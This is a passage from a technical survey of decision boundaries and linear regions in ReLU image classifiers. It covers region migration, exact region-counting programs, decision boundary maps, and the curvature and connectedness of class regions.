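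Local complexity around the data typically fell at first, then rose until the network had fitted the training examples, and later fell again. Humayun and colleagues call this last phase region migration. It began after about 10,000 steps in a fully connected network with four layers of width 200, trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps.

The density also fell around random points, so Humayun and colleagues looked for where the boundaries had gone by computing the exact regions on planes through three training images. Many neuron boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary, leaving larger regions around the training images. They also counted regions at step 95,381 in a similar network whose initial weights were eight times the usual size. Two windows near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two windows of the same area farther away contained 33,273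 and 32,018.

This arrangement lets the scores change slowly around the data and sharply between the classes. It may also help explain the extra neighbours that Gaines and Bi found, since a large region around a data point can border many small ones, but neither group tested this explanation.

### What batch normalisation changes

Humayun and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments because it pulls neuron boundaries towards the data. Before any learned adjustment, the boundary of a neuron with weights w lies at a distance |w·v − μ|/‖w‖ from a vector v of activations entering the layer, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Batch normalisation sets μ to the average of w·v over the current batch, which minimises the average squared distance. The boundary therefore passes through the middle of the data, although a learned shift can then move it.

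Adding batch normalisation to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 raised the local complexity and removed the first fall. Migration still occurred later but was weaker. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity around test images kept rising and showed no sign of migration. Most high-performing image classifiers of the time used batch normalisation, so their neuron boundaries may not move away from the data.

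### Robustness and delayed generalisation

Humayun and colleagues connect region migration to grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. They also describe "delayed robustness", a late improvement on adversarial examples. They measured it by repeatedly attacking test images, following the network's gradients to find small, damaging changes.

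In the MNIST network, accuracy on attacked images began to rise about when migration began, around step 10,000. A ResNet18 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10, also started to improve after 10,000 steps. By step 200,000, it did almost as well on attacked images as on ordinary ones. The convolutional network showed no late improvement with batch normalisation.

Wider networks and more training images made both migration and robustness appear earlier, while more randomly labelled images delayed both. Humayun and colleagues conclude that migration causes grokking, but these changes also affect many other properties of a network. They say they don't know why migration happens so late.

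Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, provide part of a theory. They add random noise to the biases and measure how much neuron boundary to expect per unit of volume around an input, averaged over the data. Their version of local complexity is approximately

LC ≈ sum over neurons of the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ ρ(z(x))

Here z(x) is the neuron's pre-activation, ‖∇z(x)‖ is how steeply it changes with the input, and ρ is the probability density of the noise. A neuron contributes most if its pre-activation is steep and close to zero. Neurons that can't affect the output at x don't count.

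Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity limits how steep the network's output is, on average, around the data. A flatter output makes it harder for gradient-based attacks to find adversarial examples. On 1,000 MNIST images, they reproduced the late fall in local complexity and saw steepness fall and robustness rise with it. But the limit also depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify changes, so if that amplification grows during training, local complexity can fall without the output becoming flatter. They observed more complicated behaviour in some settings.

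Patel and Montúfar also prove that small weights force local complexity to be low, which suggests a role for weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. This result is less informative about where the regions are, because halving all the weights and biases in a one-layer network leaves every neuron boundary in place but changes their measure, since the noise stays the same size. In experiments by Humayun and colleagues, stronger weight decay sometimes delayed or removed migration. Patel and Montúfar describe how local complexity changes during training as an open problem.

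Later papers have adopted the idea more often than tested it. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses local complexity to track delayed robustness. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) treats migration as the second of two phases of learning and calls the resulting smoothness around training examples "an essential feature for generalization".

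That claim is too strong. In the ResNet18 experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary test images levelled off before migration began, so migration can't have produced that accuracy. Migration isn't necessary for delayed generalisation either. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) studies the delay in models that have only one linear region, and so no region borders to move.

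*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) proposes a different cause, in the space of possible weights instead of the input space. On this account, generalisation comes late when training first reaches weights that fit the training examples but not the validation examples, and only later moves to weights that fit both. Changing how the examples are split between training and validation can determine whether that move is possible.

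## Computing and drawing the boundaries exactly

The simplest way to draw a decision boundary is to evaluate the network at every point of a grid and colour each point by its predicted class. *Predicting balls and strikes using TensorFlow.js* (TensorFlow, 2018), a baseball demonstration, does this with a 50 by 50 grid. It draws each point as a square ten pixels wide, whose colour shows the prediction and the network's confidence. TensorFlow Playground does something similar for every neuron. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes how a small heatmap shows each neuron's response over a square region of inputs, and a larger one shows the output. After successful training, the heatmaps usually progress from nearly straight edges in the first layer to complicated shapes in the last.

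A grid can miss anything that fits between its points. Suppose we draw the worked network in a window from −50 to 50 on both axes, using a 50 by 50 grid of points at the odd integers. The only grid point in class A is (1, 1), so the picture shows a single square instead of a band that runs out of the window at both ends. If we move the grid by one unit, a line of points falls inside each arm of the band, and both arms appear twice as wide as they are.

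A finer grid would fix this picture, but halving the spacing quadruples the number of points, and the grid could still miss something thinner. Another remedy is to estimate where the score crosses zero between two neighbouring points by assuming that it changes at a constant rate. This estimate is exact if no neuron switches between the points. Along the line x₂ = −1, the worked network's score is −0.5 at x₁ = 1 and 0.5 at x₁ = 2, which correctly puts the boundary at 1.5. The score is also −0.5 at x₁ = 0, but an estimate from x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2 would put the boundary at 1, because it ignores the neuron b₁ switching on at x₁ = 1. To place the boundary exactly, a program has to know where the neurons switch.

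Grids remain useful because they work for any network, including transformers and networks with smooth activation functions. The exact methods below need a piecewise-linear network.

### SplineCam

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, present a program that finds every neuron boundary inside a flat polygon chosen by the user. For a network with two inputs, the polygon is a window onto the input space. For a larger network, it is part of a slice. Every point on a slice has the form p + ue₁ + ve₂, where p is a fixed input, e₁ and e₂ are two directions, and u and v are the coordinates on the slice. A first-layer neuron's pre-activation is then

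(w·e₁)u + (w·e₂)v + (w·p + b)

Setting this to zero gives a line in u and v, however many inputs the network has. SplineCam uses these lines as follows:

1. Find all the points where the first-layer lines cross one another or the edges of the polygon.
2. Sort the points along each line and connect neighbouring ones, which produces a network of points and edges.
3. Find the small polygons in it. Start with an edge on the outer border and look for the shortest other path between its two ends. The edge and the path enclose one polygon. Then search from the other side of each inner edge on that path, and continue until every inner edge has served once in each direction.
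4. In each small polygon, compute the effective weights of every second-layer neuron. These give the neuron a straight line there. Keep only the part inside the polygon, and use these lines to cut it up as in steps 1 to 3.
5. Repeat step 4 for every later hidden layer. In each of the final polygons, draw the line where the output is zero.

In the worked network, the two first-layer lines cut the square from −3 to 3 on both axes into four smaller squares. In the upper right square, b₁ and b₂ have the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 2. SplineCam has to stop these lines at the edges of the small square, because the effective weights change there. If the first line continued into the lower right square, it would pass through (2, −1), where t is 2 instead of 1. The correct lines in that square are x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2, and in the upper left they are x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 2. In the lower left, both pre-activations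 are constant, so neither neuron has a line there.

These cuts produce the network's ten activation regions. In six of them, the output is zero along a segment. These segments join to form the two bent edges of class A, with no extra step needed to find the bends.

Humayun and colleagues describe the last step for a network with one output. One of their pictures of VGG11, an image classifier with 200 classes, highlights every point where two classes have equal probability. Some of these points may not be on the decision boundary, because a third class may have a higher probability there.

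### SkelEx and BoundEx

Pukowski and Lu (2023), in *SkelEx and BoundEx*, handle several classes directly. Their first program, SkelEx, stores each neuron's complete output function as polygons with a value at every corner. To apply a ReLU, it adds a corner wherever the function crosses zero along an edge, changes negative values to zero, and merges neighbouring polygons with the same slope. It then overlays the functions for a whole layer and sums their weighted values to get the next layer's pre-activations.

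Because of the merging, SkelEx tracks linear regions, whereas SplineCam tracks activation regions. For the worked network, SkelEx would finish with seven polygons instead of ten.

BoundEx compares the resulting score functions in each polygon and splits the polygon wherever the highest-scoring class changes. Joining the pieces that belong to the same class gives the decision regions. One can then classify a new input by checking which region contains it, without running the network.

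Pukowski and Lu tested both programs only on data with two inputs, because the geometry software they used can't handle polygons in higher dimensions. In their pictures, many of the lines have no effect on the decision boundary.

### What an exact picture costs

SplineCam does all its cutting in the plane, so its running time depends much more on the number of regions and the size of the layers than on the number of inputs. Humayun and colleagues report these times on a machine with eight graphics processors:

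| Network | Regions on the slice | Time | Time per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 1,000 neurons, 8,002 inputs, random weights | 132,569 | 134 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| Small convolutional network, first slice | 60,455 | 5.0 minutes | 0.005 seconds |
| Small convolutional network, second slice | 119,895 | 14.0 minutes | 0.007 seconds |
| VGG16, 138 million parameters | about 1,000 | about 7 minutes | 0.4 seconds |

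For a single layer of n neurons, the running time was at most about n²/5,000 seconds, so doubling the neurons could quadruple it. Extra inputs made the program slightly faster, because fewer of the lines crossed the chosen square. In VGG11, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the area of the slice.

Each region of VGG16 took about 400 times as long to compute as a region of the one-layer network. Much of the difference probably comes from the convolutions, which SplineCam has to treat as very large matrices. The calculation also needs double precision, which uses twice as much memory as the usual single precision.

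### AffineLens and searches beyond the plane

In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) search the full input space instead of a slice, though only inside a bounded region such as a box. They argue that sampling can systematically miss small regions that matter, especially near the decision boundary. Their program uses linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints.

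For each first-layer neuron, the program checks whether the pre-activation can be zero anywhere in the box. If it can't, the neuron is always on or always off throughout the box, and the search can ignore it. The remaining neurons cut the box into pieces. The program starts with the piece that contains a chosen point, checks which of its sides lead to another piece, and moves on to any piece it hasn't visited yet. Once it has found them all, it does the same inside each piece with the next layer's neurons.

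In the upper right square of the worked network, for example, t − 1 ranges from −1 to 5, so b₁ cuts the square. In the lower left square, t − 1 is −1 everywhere, so the program can skip b₁.

This procedure finds every piece, at least in exact arithmetic. Each box or piece that the program cuts up is convex, so a straight line between any two of its parts stays inside it. The line crosses the cuts one at a time unless it hits a corner, which a slight shift avoids. The program can therefore reach every part by crossing one side after another.

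Wei and colleagues counted regions within a box where each input ranges from −1 to 1, using networks with up to five inputs. Their largest reported counts were 2,149,855 regions for one layer of 64 neurons with five inputs, and 2,294,901 for four layers of 32 neurons with four inputs. Their two-input networks had up to ten layers.

### Comparing architectures by their regions

Wei and colleagues conclude that greater width and greater depth both add many regions. But a wider or deeper network in their experiments also has more neurons. Three of the arrangements they tested have 64 neurons in total, which allows a fairer comparison:

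| Arrangement | Regions with three inputs | Regions with four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 64 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
| Two layers of 32 | 12,442 | 256,653 |
| Four layers of 16 | 10,524 | 163,502 |

The counts in each column differ by less than a factor of two, and the deepest network has the fewest regions in both columns. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, which does not depend separately on the number of layers.

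Wei and colleagues widened one layer at a time in a network with five layers of 32 neurons. During the first 50 epochs, widening an early layer produced more regions than widening a late one.

Residual connections had a larger effect. Wei and colleagues trained networks of width 32 to separate two interlocking crescents, with and without these connections. After 5,000 epochs, the counts were:

| Residual connections | Regions with them | Regions without them |
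|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,449 | 3,518 |
| 3 | 9,439 | 4,786 |
| 4 | 21,263 | 7,026 |

The connections create no borders themselves, so the extra regions must come from the inputs that later layers receive and from the different weights that training produces.

SplineCam gives region counts for convolutional networks. On the same slice, a fully connected network trained on MNIST had 318 regions and a convolutional one had 8,814. On Fashion-MNIST, the counts were 1,364 and 28,222. The convolutional networks had slightly fewer parameters (39,780 compared with 44,860) but more neurons, because a filter's weights count once among the parameters while the filter supplies a neuron at every position in the image. The fully connected networks had only 150 hidden neurons.

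Wei and colleagues compared pictures of convolutional and fully connected networks, with two randomly chosen input pixels as the axes. The convolutional networks' regions often looked like a regular grid, while the fully connected networks' regions were irregular. The researchers attribute the regularity to the convolutional design, but the choice of axes may explain part of it. A first-layer neuron in a convolutional network receives only a small patch of the image. If the two pixels are too far apart to share a patch, each first-layer neuron depends on at most one of them, so its line in the picture must be horizontal or vertical whatever the network has learned.

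More regions don't necessarily mean a better classifier. Humayun and colleagues found that data augmentation made the regions around test images much denser in VGG11 but had less effect in VGG16. They take higher density as a sign of better generalisation, but with augmentation both networks reached about 51% accuracy, even though VGG16 had denser regions overall. The later work on region migration also found that density around the data can fall while a network becomes more robust.

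### Why full enumeration stops at small inputs

Even a single layer can create too many regions to list. If a network has d inputs and d first-layer neurons, and each neuron switches at a certain value of a different input, the layer divides the input space into 2^d regions. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, that is about 10^236.

A smaller box doesn't necessarily contain fewer regions. If each neuron switches halfway between black and white, all the regions meet at the uniform grey image, and even a tiny box around that image contains part of every region. A two-dimensional slice contains far fewer, because 784 lines can cut a plane into at most 307,721 pieces.

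Faster programs raise the limit only a little. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists regions to prove that control systems are stable. The regions inside one first-layer region don't depend on those inside another, so its program can process them in parallel. For a network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, it found all 6,370,164 regions in the chosen domain in 940 seconds. Two competing programs had not finished after an hour. At that rate, listing 2^d regions would take about two days for d = 30 inputs and five years for d = 40.

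*Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023) reports another large speed-up, of more than 20 times, from subdividing the edges of regions on a graphics processor. This method also faces exponential growth as the number of inputs rises.

These figures don't apply to every network. Yarbrough and colleagues tested another eight-input network, with two layers of 64 neurons, that had only 734 regions in its domain. They also note that just counting the regions of a one-layer network is #P-complete, so no method is likely to be efficient in all cases. For almost all weights, though, the formula in the previous section immediately gives a single layer's total over the whole input space. The practical obstacle is that listing the regions takes at least as many steps as there are regions.

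### What "exact" covers

An exact count applies only to the domain the researchers chose. For one layer of 16 neurons with four inputs, Wei and colleagues found 852 regions, while Gaines and Bi found 2,517. Both can be right, because 2,517 is the total for the whole input space and 852 covers only the box where each input is between −1 and 1. Except in degenerate cases, training can't change the total for such a layer, but it can move regions into or out of the box.

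Each polygon on a slice is a cross-section of a region that may extend far beyond the slice, and regions that the slice misses don't appear. The lines are still in the right places, because SplineCam calculates them from the weights instead of estimating them from samples.

Rounding also limits how exact these computations are. One layer of 16 neurons with five inputs should have 6,885 regions, but the searches by Gaines and Bi found an average of 6,884.87, so at least one search missed a region, probably because of rounding. Special weights can cause larger errors. Yarbrough and colleagues report that one competing program gave wrong results when many neuron boundaries met at a single point.

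Finally, the network in the picture may not be the standard one. For simplicity, Humayun and colleagues replaced the max-pooling in VGG11 and VGG16 with average pooling and strided convolutions (filters that skip positions). Their pictures are exact for these modified networks, but the original networks may have different boundaries.

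## Picturing boundaries when the input has thousands of dimensions

A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Researchers draw a classifier's boundary in such a space using either a projection or a slice. A projection flattens points from the whole space onto the page and distorts the distances between them. A slice preserves distances within a chosen plane but leaves out everything outside it.

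Both errors appear even if we draw the worked network, which has two inputs, on a single line. If we project the plane by keeping only x₁, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) land on the same spot. The first is in class A and the second is in class B, so no border on the line can separate them. If we take a slice along x₂ = 1, every point has the right class, and class A runs from x₁ = 0.5 to x₁ = 1.5. The boundary on this slice is 0.5 away from (1, 1), but the nearest boundary point in the plane is only 0.35 away, diagonally.

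### Projecting each layer's activations

In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2016) used t-SNE to project hidden-layer activations for 2,000 test images at a time. t-SNE is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, but it preserves longer distances less faithfully. Each image becomes a dot coloured by its true class. t-SNE doesn't use the class labels, so any grouping by colour comes from the activations.

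They scored each plot by its "neighbourhood hit", the average share of a dot's six nearest neighbours on the page that belong to its own class. SVHN in the table is a set of photographs of house numbers:

| Images | What the plot shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer before training | 84% |
| MNIST | Last hidden layer after training | 98% |
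| SVHN | Last hidden layer before training | 21% |
| SVHN | First hidden layer after training | 53% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer after training | 67% |
| SVHN | Last hidden layer of a convolutional network | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Last hidden layer of a convolutional network | 53% |

As in the probe results from earlier sections, the classes in the SVHN rows separate better after training and in later layers. The CIFAR-10 row shows a limit of the method, because the dots in that plot overlap heavily even though the network classified 78.7% of the images correctly by making flat cuts in the same activation space. Rauber and colleagues therefore hold that clear separation in a plot implies an easy classification task, but that overlap doesn't imply a difficult one.

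Their most useful finding came from the SVHN plots, where each digit formed two clusters, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark backgrounds. They guessed that this variation was making the task harder, so they ran the images through a filter that keeps only edges. Accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points in the fully connected network and by 0.65 points in the convolutional one.

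Comparing plots of different layers is harder, because t-SNE can rearrange whole clusters after a small change in the data. Rauber and colleagues started every layer's plot from the first layer's layout. In a network trained on MNIST, the clusters stayed in nearly the same places across four layers and became tighter. But the shared starting layout favours this stability, so the plots are only weak evidence that the later layers do little more than refine the clusters.

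### Mapping neurons by similarity

Rauber and colleagues also drew maps in which each dot is a neuron. They defined the dissimilarity of two neurons as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between their outputs over the test images. Two neurons have a dissimilarity of 0 if their outputs always rise and fall together or always move in opposite directions. A second projection method, multidimensional scaling, then placed the neurons so that the distances between them on the page matched their dissimilarities as closely as possible.

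They coloured each neuron by how well its output distinguished the digit 8 from other digits. The best neurons were scattered over the map before training but close together afterwards. On SVHN, they gave each neuron the colour of the digit it distinguished best, and the map split into groups of mostly one colour. Neuron 460, in the group for the digit 3, responded strongly to 3s on a light background, but also to a 5 that looked like a 3.

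These maps show which neurons have similar outputs, but not how strongly the output layer relies on any of them. The colours are relative because the scores for each class are scaled across neurons, so a brightly coloured neuron may still distinguish its class poorly.

### Decision boundary maps

A plot of dots has no boundary in it. A decision boundary map fills in the space between the dots as follows:

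1. Project a set of inputs onto the page.
2. Train an inverse projection, which turns positions on the page back into inputs.
3. Apply it to every pixel of the picture to create a synthetic input for that pixel.
4. Run the classifier on the synthetic inputs and colour each pixel by the predicted class.

Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, examined the inputs that three such programs, DBM, SDBM and DeepView, create. They first used three measurements of each iris flower, so that they could draw the synthetic inputs in three-dimensional space. In every case, the inputs formed a curved surface passing through or near the data. The lines on the map show only where this surface cuts the true boundary.

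The choice of surface can change the picture considerably. One of the classifiers, a decision tree, had a class with two separate regions, but only DBM's map, out of the three maps of this tree, showed two zones for that class.

For data with more dimensions, Wang and Telea took the 120 nearest neighbours of each point and counted how many perpendicular directions were needed to account for 95% of the variation among them. The average was 53 for MNIST images, but it fell to between 2 and 6 after projection and inverse projection, depending on the program. For the synthetic inputs behind the maps' pixels, the figure was almost exactly 2 with DBM and SDBM, and about 2.2 with DeepView. A finer grid brought DeepView's highest values close to 2 as well. Wang and Telea have since worked on *LCIP* (2026), an inverse projection that lets the user move the surface through the data space, although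 each picture still shows only one surface.

In *ShapDBM*, Watkin, Archambault and Telea (2026) replace each image's pixels with Shapley values before projecting the images. These values estimate how much each pixel contributes to the classifier's output, averaged over many combinations of the other pixels. Images that the classifier treats alike then land close together even if their pixels differ. The inverse projection still produces ordinary images, so the classifier can run on them.

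To score a map, they check how many images land on a pixel with the colour of the network's prediction for them:

| Dataset | Map from pixels | Map from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| MNIST | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| Four classes from CIFAR-10 | 49.4% | 44.4% |

The SVHN map made from pixels is broken into many small islands, while the map made from Shapley values has much larger zones. Both maps show the same network, which is 95.3% accurate, so the islands aren't evidence of a poor classifier. But the larger zones aren't necessarily closer to the true shape of the regions, because Shapley values are computed from the classifier's output and so tend to group images by predicted class. The score also tests only the map pixels where an image landed. Computing the Shapley values for SVHN took about 21 hours.

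On the new map, only the digits 3 and 7 have several zones, which correspond to different combinations of light and dark. Watkin and colleagues conclude that Rauber and colleagues were wrong to see a split in every digit. But the two pictures show different things, because a class can form two clusters of activations inside a single decision region, and a curved surface can cut a single region into several zones. Watkin and colleagues also applied the edge filter only to 3s and 7s and gained 1.3 percentage points. This gain is hard to interpret, because filtering only those digits marks their images, and nobody knows the class of a new image in advance.

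### Planes through three images

Slices don't require an inverse projection, and the methods in the previous section can draw them. The main decision is where to put the plane.

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, plotted decision regions on planes through three images from CIFAR-10. On planes through images with randomly shuffled pixels, one or two classes covered nearly everything. They explain this with a theorem: if a network's output changes slowly enough with its input, it is almost constant over most of a high-dimensional cube. The structure near real images takes up only a tiny part of the space, so a randomly placed plane will probably miss it.

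They then trained the same architecture several times from different random starting weights. For each pair of networks, they compared predictions at 2,500 points on each of 500 planes and called the share of matching predictions the reproducibility score. With standard gradient descent, the results were:

| Architecture | Matching predictions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 95.3% |
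| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Convolutional networks produced similar regions, with or without residual connections, and the widest ones had the most consistent regions across runs. Fully connected networks, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer (which mixes information between image patches using fully connected layers) produced regions that differed from those of the convolutional networks and from one another. Accuracy may explain part of this, since less accurate networks can differ in more of their predictions, but MLP-Mixer was both more accurate and less reproducible than the transformer.

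Even two runs of ResNet-18 disagreed at about one point in six, so some details of a slice come from the particular training run rather than the architecture or the task. Slices varied most between runs in networks just wide enough to fit most of their training data. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and varied the width of ResNet-18. At about a sixth of the standard width, the regions on the planes broke into many small fragments, which changed from run to run. Much narrower networks and standard-width ones had smoother, more reproducible regions.

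Wider networks also fitted almost all of the wrong labels, but with fewer fragments and more space around the mislabelled images. This suggests that not all of the narrower network's fragments were needed to fit those labels.

### Fifty directions towards the boundary

Planes through images show what lies between the images, but the nearest boundary may be in another direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, start from a single image and search for directions in which the boundary is close. To find a change δ to the image x, they minimise

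1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so the first term shrinks as that probability falls. The second term penalises large changes, and the program adjusts κ to find a small one. The changed image must be misclassified, and its pixel values must stay within the valid range.

After finding one direction, the program searches again, requiring δ to be perpendicular to every direction already found. It repeats this until it has 50 directions for each image. Each search may miss a shorter route, so the results are upper limits on the distance.

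We can do the first two searches by hand in the worked network, starting at (1, 1). The nearest boundary is 0.35 away along the diagonal. The only perpendicular direction runs parallel to the edges of class A at first, and it reaches the boundary only because the band bends further on. They meet at (2.5, −0.5), which is 2.12 away, six times as far. If the boundary were a single flat cut, a step perpendicular to the shortest route would never reach it. So if many perpendicular directions have a boundary nearby, the boundary bends around the image or several classes have borders close to the image.

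The experiment used two architectures trained on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. Each had one version with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Paiton and colleagues measured distances for 100 test images, ten per class, that the networks classified correctly. From their published accuracies for ResNet-50, we can work out how many of the 100 images changed class within a given distance:

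| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

A distance of 0.25, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about one of its 255 steps. With ordinary training, a move of this size was enough to change the prediction for 89 of the 100 images, even in the tenth direction.

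The boundary could still be far away between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues searched for the boundary along 100 random mixtures of the directions in each subspace. The distances grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, although in a few cases the boundary was much farther away between two directions than along either of them. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous areas near an image and aren't isolated points or the tips of sharp spikes.

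This conclusion covers 50 of 3,072 dimensions, because the program stopped there to save computing time. It also leaves out mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the valid range of pixel values. In some subspaces, this excluded up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinarily trained network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded distances were probably longer than average. On MNIST, where most pixels are close to fully black or white, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

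The two architectures gave similar distances to the boundary under ordinary training, and adversarial training changed those distances much more than the choice of architecture did. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than the architecture. But their evidence is limited to residual networks, and Somepalli and colleagues found the clearest differences between convolutional networks and other families. Both results can be true because networks can have boundaries at similar distances but with different classes on the other side.

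### How curved the boundary is

Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits a bend, so a flat boundary has a curvature of 0. A boundary in a space of 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, each measured along a different perpendicular direction in the boundary. In Paiton and colleagues' convention, a positive value means the boundary bends towards the image and a negative value means it bends away.

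To calculate these values, they treat the boundary near a point as a landscape, in which one input coordinate is a height g that depends on all the others. They obtain the slopes ∇g and the matrix H of second derivatives of g from the difference between two class scores. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of

s = −(I + ∇g∇gᵀ)⁻¹H / √(1 + ‖∇g‖²)

where I is the identity matrix. Restricting s to chosen directions gives the curvature inside a subspace. A ReLU network would be unsuitable for this, because its boundary consists of flat pieces and all the bending is at the joins. The networks in the curvature tests used ELU, which curves smoothly for negative inputs.

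For ResNet-50, they measured curvature for 50 images, with ten directions each. The boundary curved more in the directions found by the search than in random ones. Its average curvature near the images tended to be negative after ordinary training, and adversarial training made the boundary flatter. A smaller test on WideResNet-70, with ten images and eight directions each, showed largely the same pattern.

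In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found that the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, with the curvature biased towards negative values. Many of the strongly curved directions were the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of these directions and measured what share of the length of various changes to the images lay within them. The share was 0.64 in one network and 0.60 in another for adversarial changes, and 0.25 for random noise, which is about what chance would give for 200 dimensions out of 3,072.

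Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas contain errors. They tested two of these formulas on spheres, where every curvature should equal 1 divided by the radius. One, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's thesis, was wrong by more than 100,000 in the worst case. This formula removes the direction perpendicular to the boundary without first scaling the gradient to length 1. Fawzi and colleagues print the same expression but describe it as a projection onto the boundary. A projection would require that scaling, so their calculations may have included it.

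The other formula, by Poole and colleagues, was wrong by an average of 0.1 for a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. Including one extra curvature of zero in the average would cause exactly this error, but the effect would be negligible with thousands of dimensions. The new method also finds negative average curvature after ordinary training, so that earlier result doesn't depend on the disputed formulas.

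### Whether each class has one region

Fawzi and colleagues also asked whether images with the same predicted class lie in one connected region. They tried to join two such images with a straight line. If the line left the class, they moved its midpoint to the nearest point they could find inside the class and repeated the process on each half. They tested CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, on 1,000 pairs in each of three settings: two ordinary images, an ordinary image and an adversarial example, and an ordinary image and random noise altered to get the same prediction. They found a path that stayed inside the class for every pair.

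About 80% of straight lines between two images in the same class stayed in that class. Mixtures of five or more images from one class usually fell outside it, so the regions aren't convex. One slice of the input space shows a straight line passing through four other regions, even though a bent path connects its ends without leaving their region.

The worked network shows how this can mislead. On the line x₁ + x₂ = −1, class A appears as two separate intervals, one around (2, −3) and one around (−3, 2), but in the plane the bent band joins them. Separate patches on a slice may therefore belong to the same region. A path that stays inside one patch still proves that its ends are in the same region.

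*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for correctly classified ship images in CIFAR-10. 89% of the straight lines between pairs of these images stayed in the ship class, and chains of such lines connected every pair. The paper concludes that the region is star-shaped, but chains between images don't establish that. A star-shaped region must contain a single point that can be joined to every other point in the region by a straight line that stays inside it.

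A connected region can still have holes. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, joined four images of the same predicted class into a loop and tried to fill it with a surface that stayed in the class. They divided the surface into ever smaller patches and moved any new corner that fell outside the class back into it. They filled all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers, at a resolution of about half a brightness step per pixel. On CIFAR-100, they filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained networks that they had adjusted to predict a variety of classes.

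The test can miss holes smaller than its resolution. It also can't detect an enclosed pocket of another class at any resolution, because a surface can always pass around the pocket. Neither experiment rules out small separate regions that contain none of the tested images.

### What a flat picture can establish

Each point on a slice is a real input, and its colour shows the class the classifier predicts for it. A slice can therefore show that a class occurs at a certain place, and it can give an upper limit on the distance from an image to the boundary. The boundary may be closer in a direction outside the slice. A decision boundary map also shows the classifier's actual predictions for its synthetic inputs, but distances on the map don't give even an upper limit, because the inverse projection may stretch or shrink them.

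The choice of plane can systematically hide the nearest boundaries. Fawzi and colleagues found that the difference between two images had only about 0.1 of its length in the 200 strongly curved directions, less than half the figure for random noise. A plane through three images contains only combinations of such differences, so it largely avoids the directions that adversarial changes favour. A plane through one of those images along two of the directions found by Paiton and colleagues can show a boundary very close to the image, and both pictures would be accurate.

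Averages over many slices support broader claims, such as how often two training runs agree on planes of a given kind. But they can't prove that no boundary lies within a certain distance of an image, because all the planes could miss a nearby boundary. For a piecewise-linear network, one way to prove this is to check every linear region within that distance.

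## What a picture of one neuron's boundary shows and leaves out

A slice through the input space of an image classifier shows only a thin section of each neuron's boundary. When a network has two inputs, one picture can show a neuron's whole boundary inside the chosen window. The most detailed pictures of single neurons therefore come from networks that learn an image or a map from two coordinates.

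### Forty-eight neurons learn a bottle

In the GINN study, Darlow and Storkey trained the pixel-predicting network from the first section on a black-and-white image of a bottle with a diamond at its centre. The network has three hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons. Training took 1,280,000 steps, each with 128 randomly chosen pixels, and the learning rate fell gradually to zero. An interactive tool lets users select any of the 48 neurons and follow its line through training. It covers four training runs, three that went well and one in which the network never learned the diamond.

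First-layer lines were straight and lines from later layers bent, as the theory requires. Third-layer lines also bent where they crossed first-layer lines, even though the first layer affects the third only through the second.

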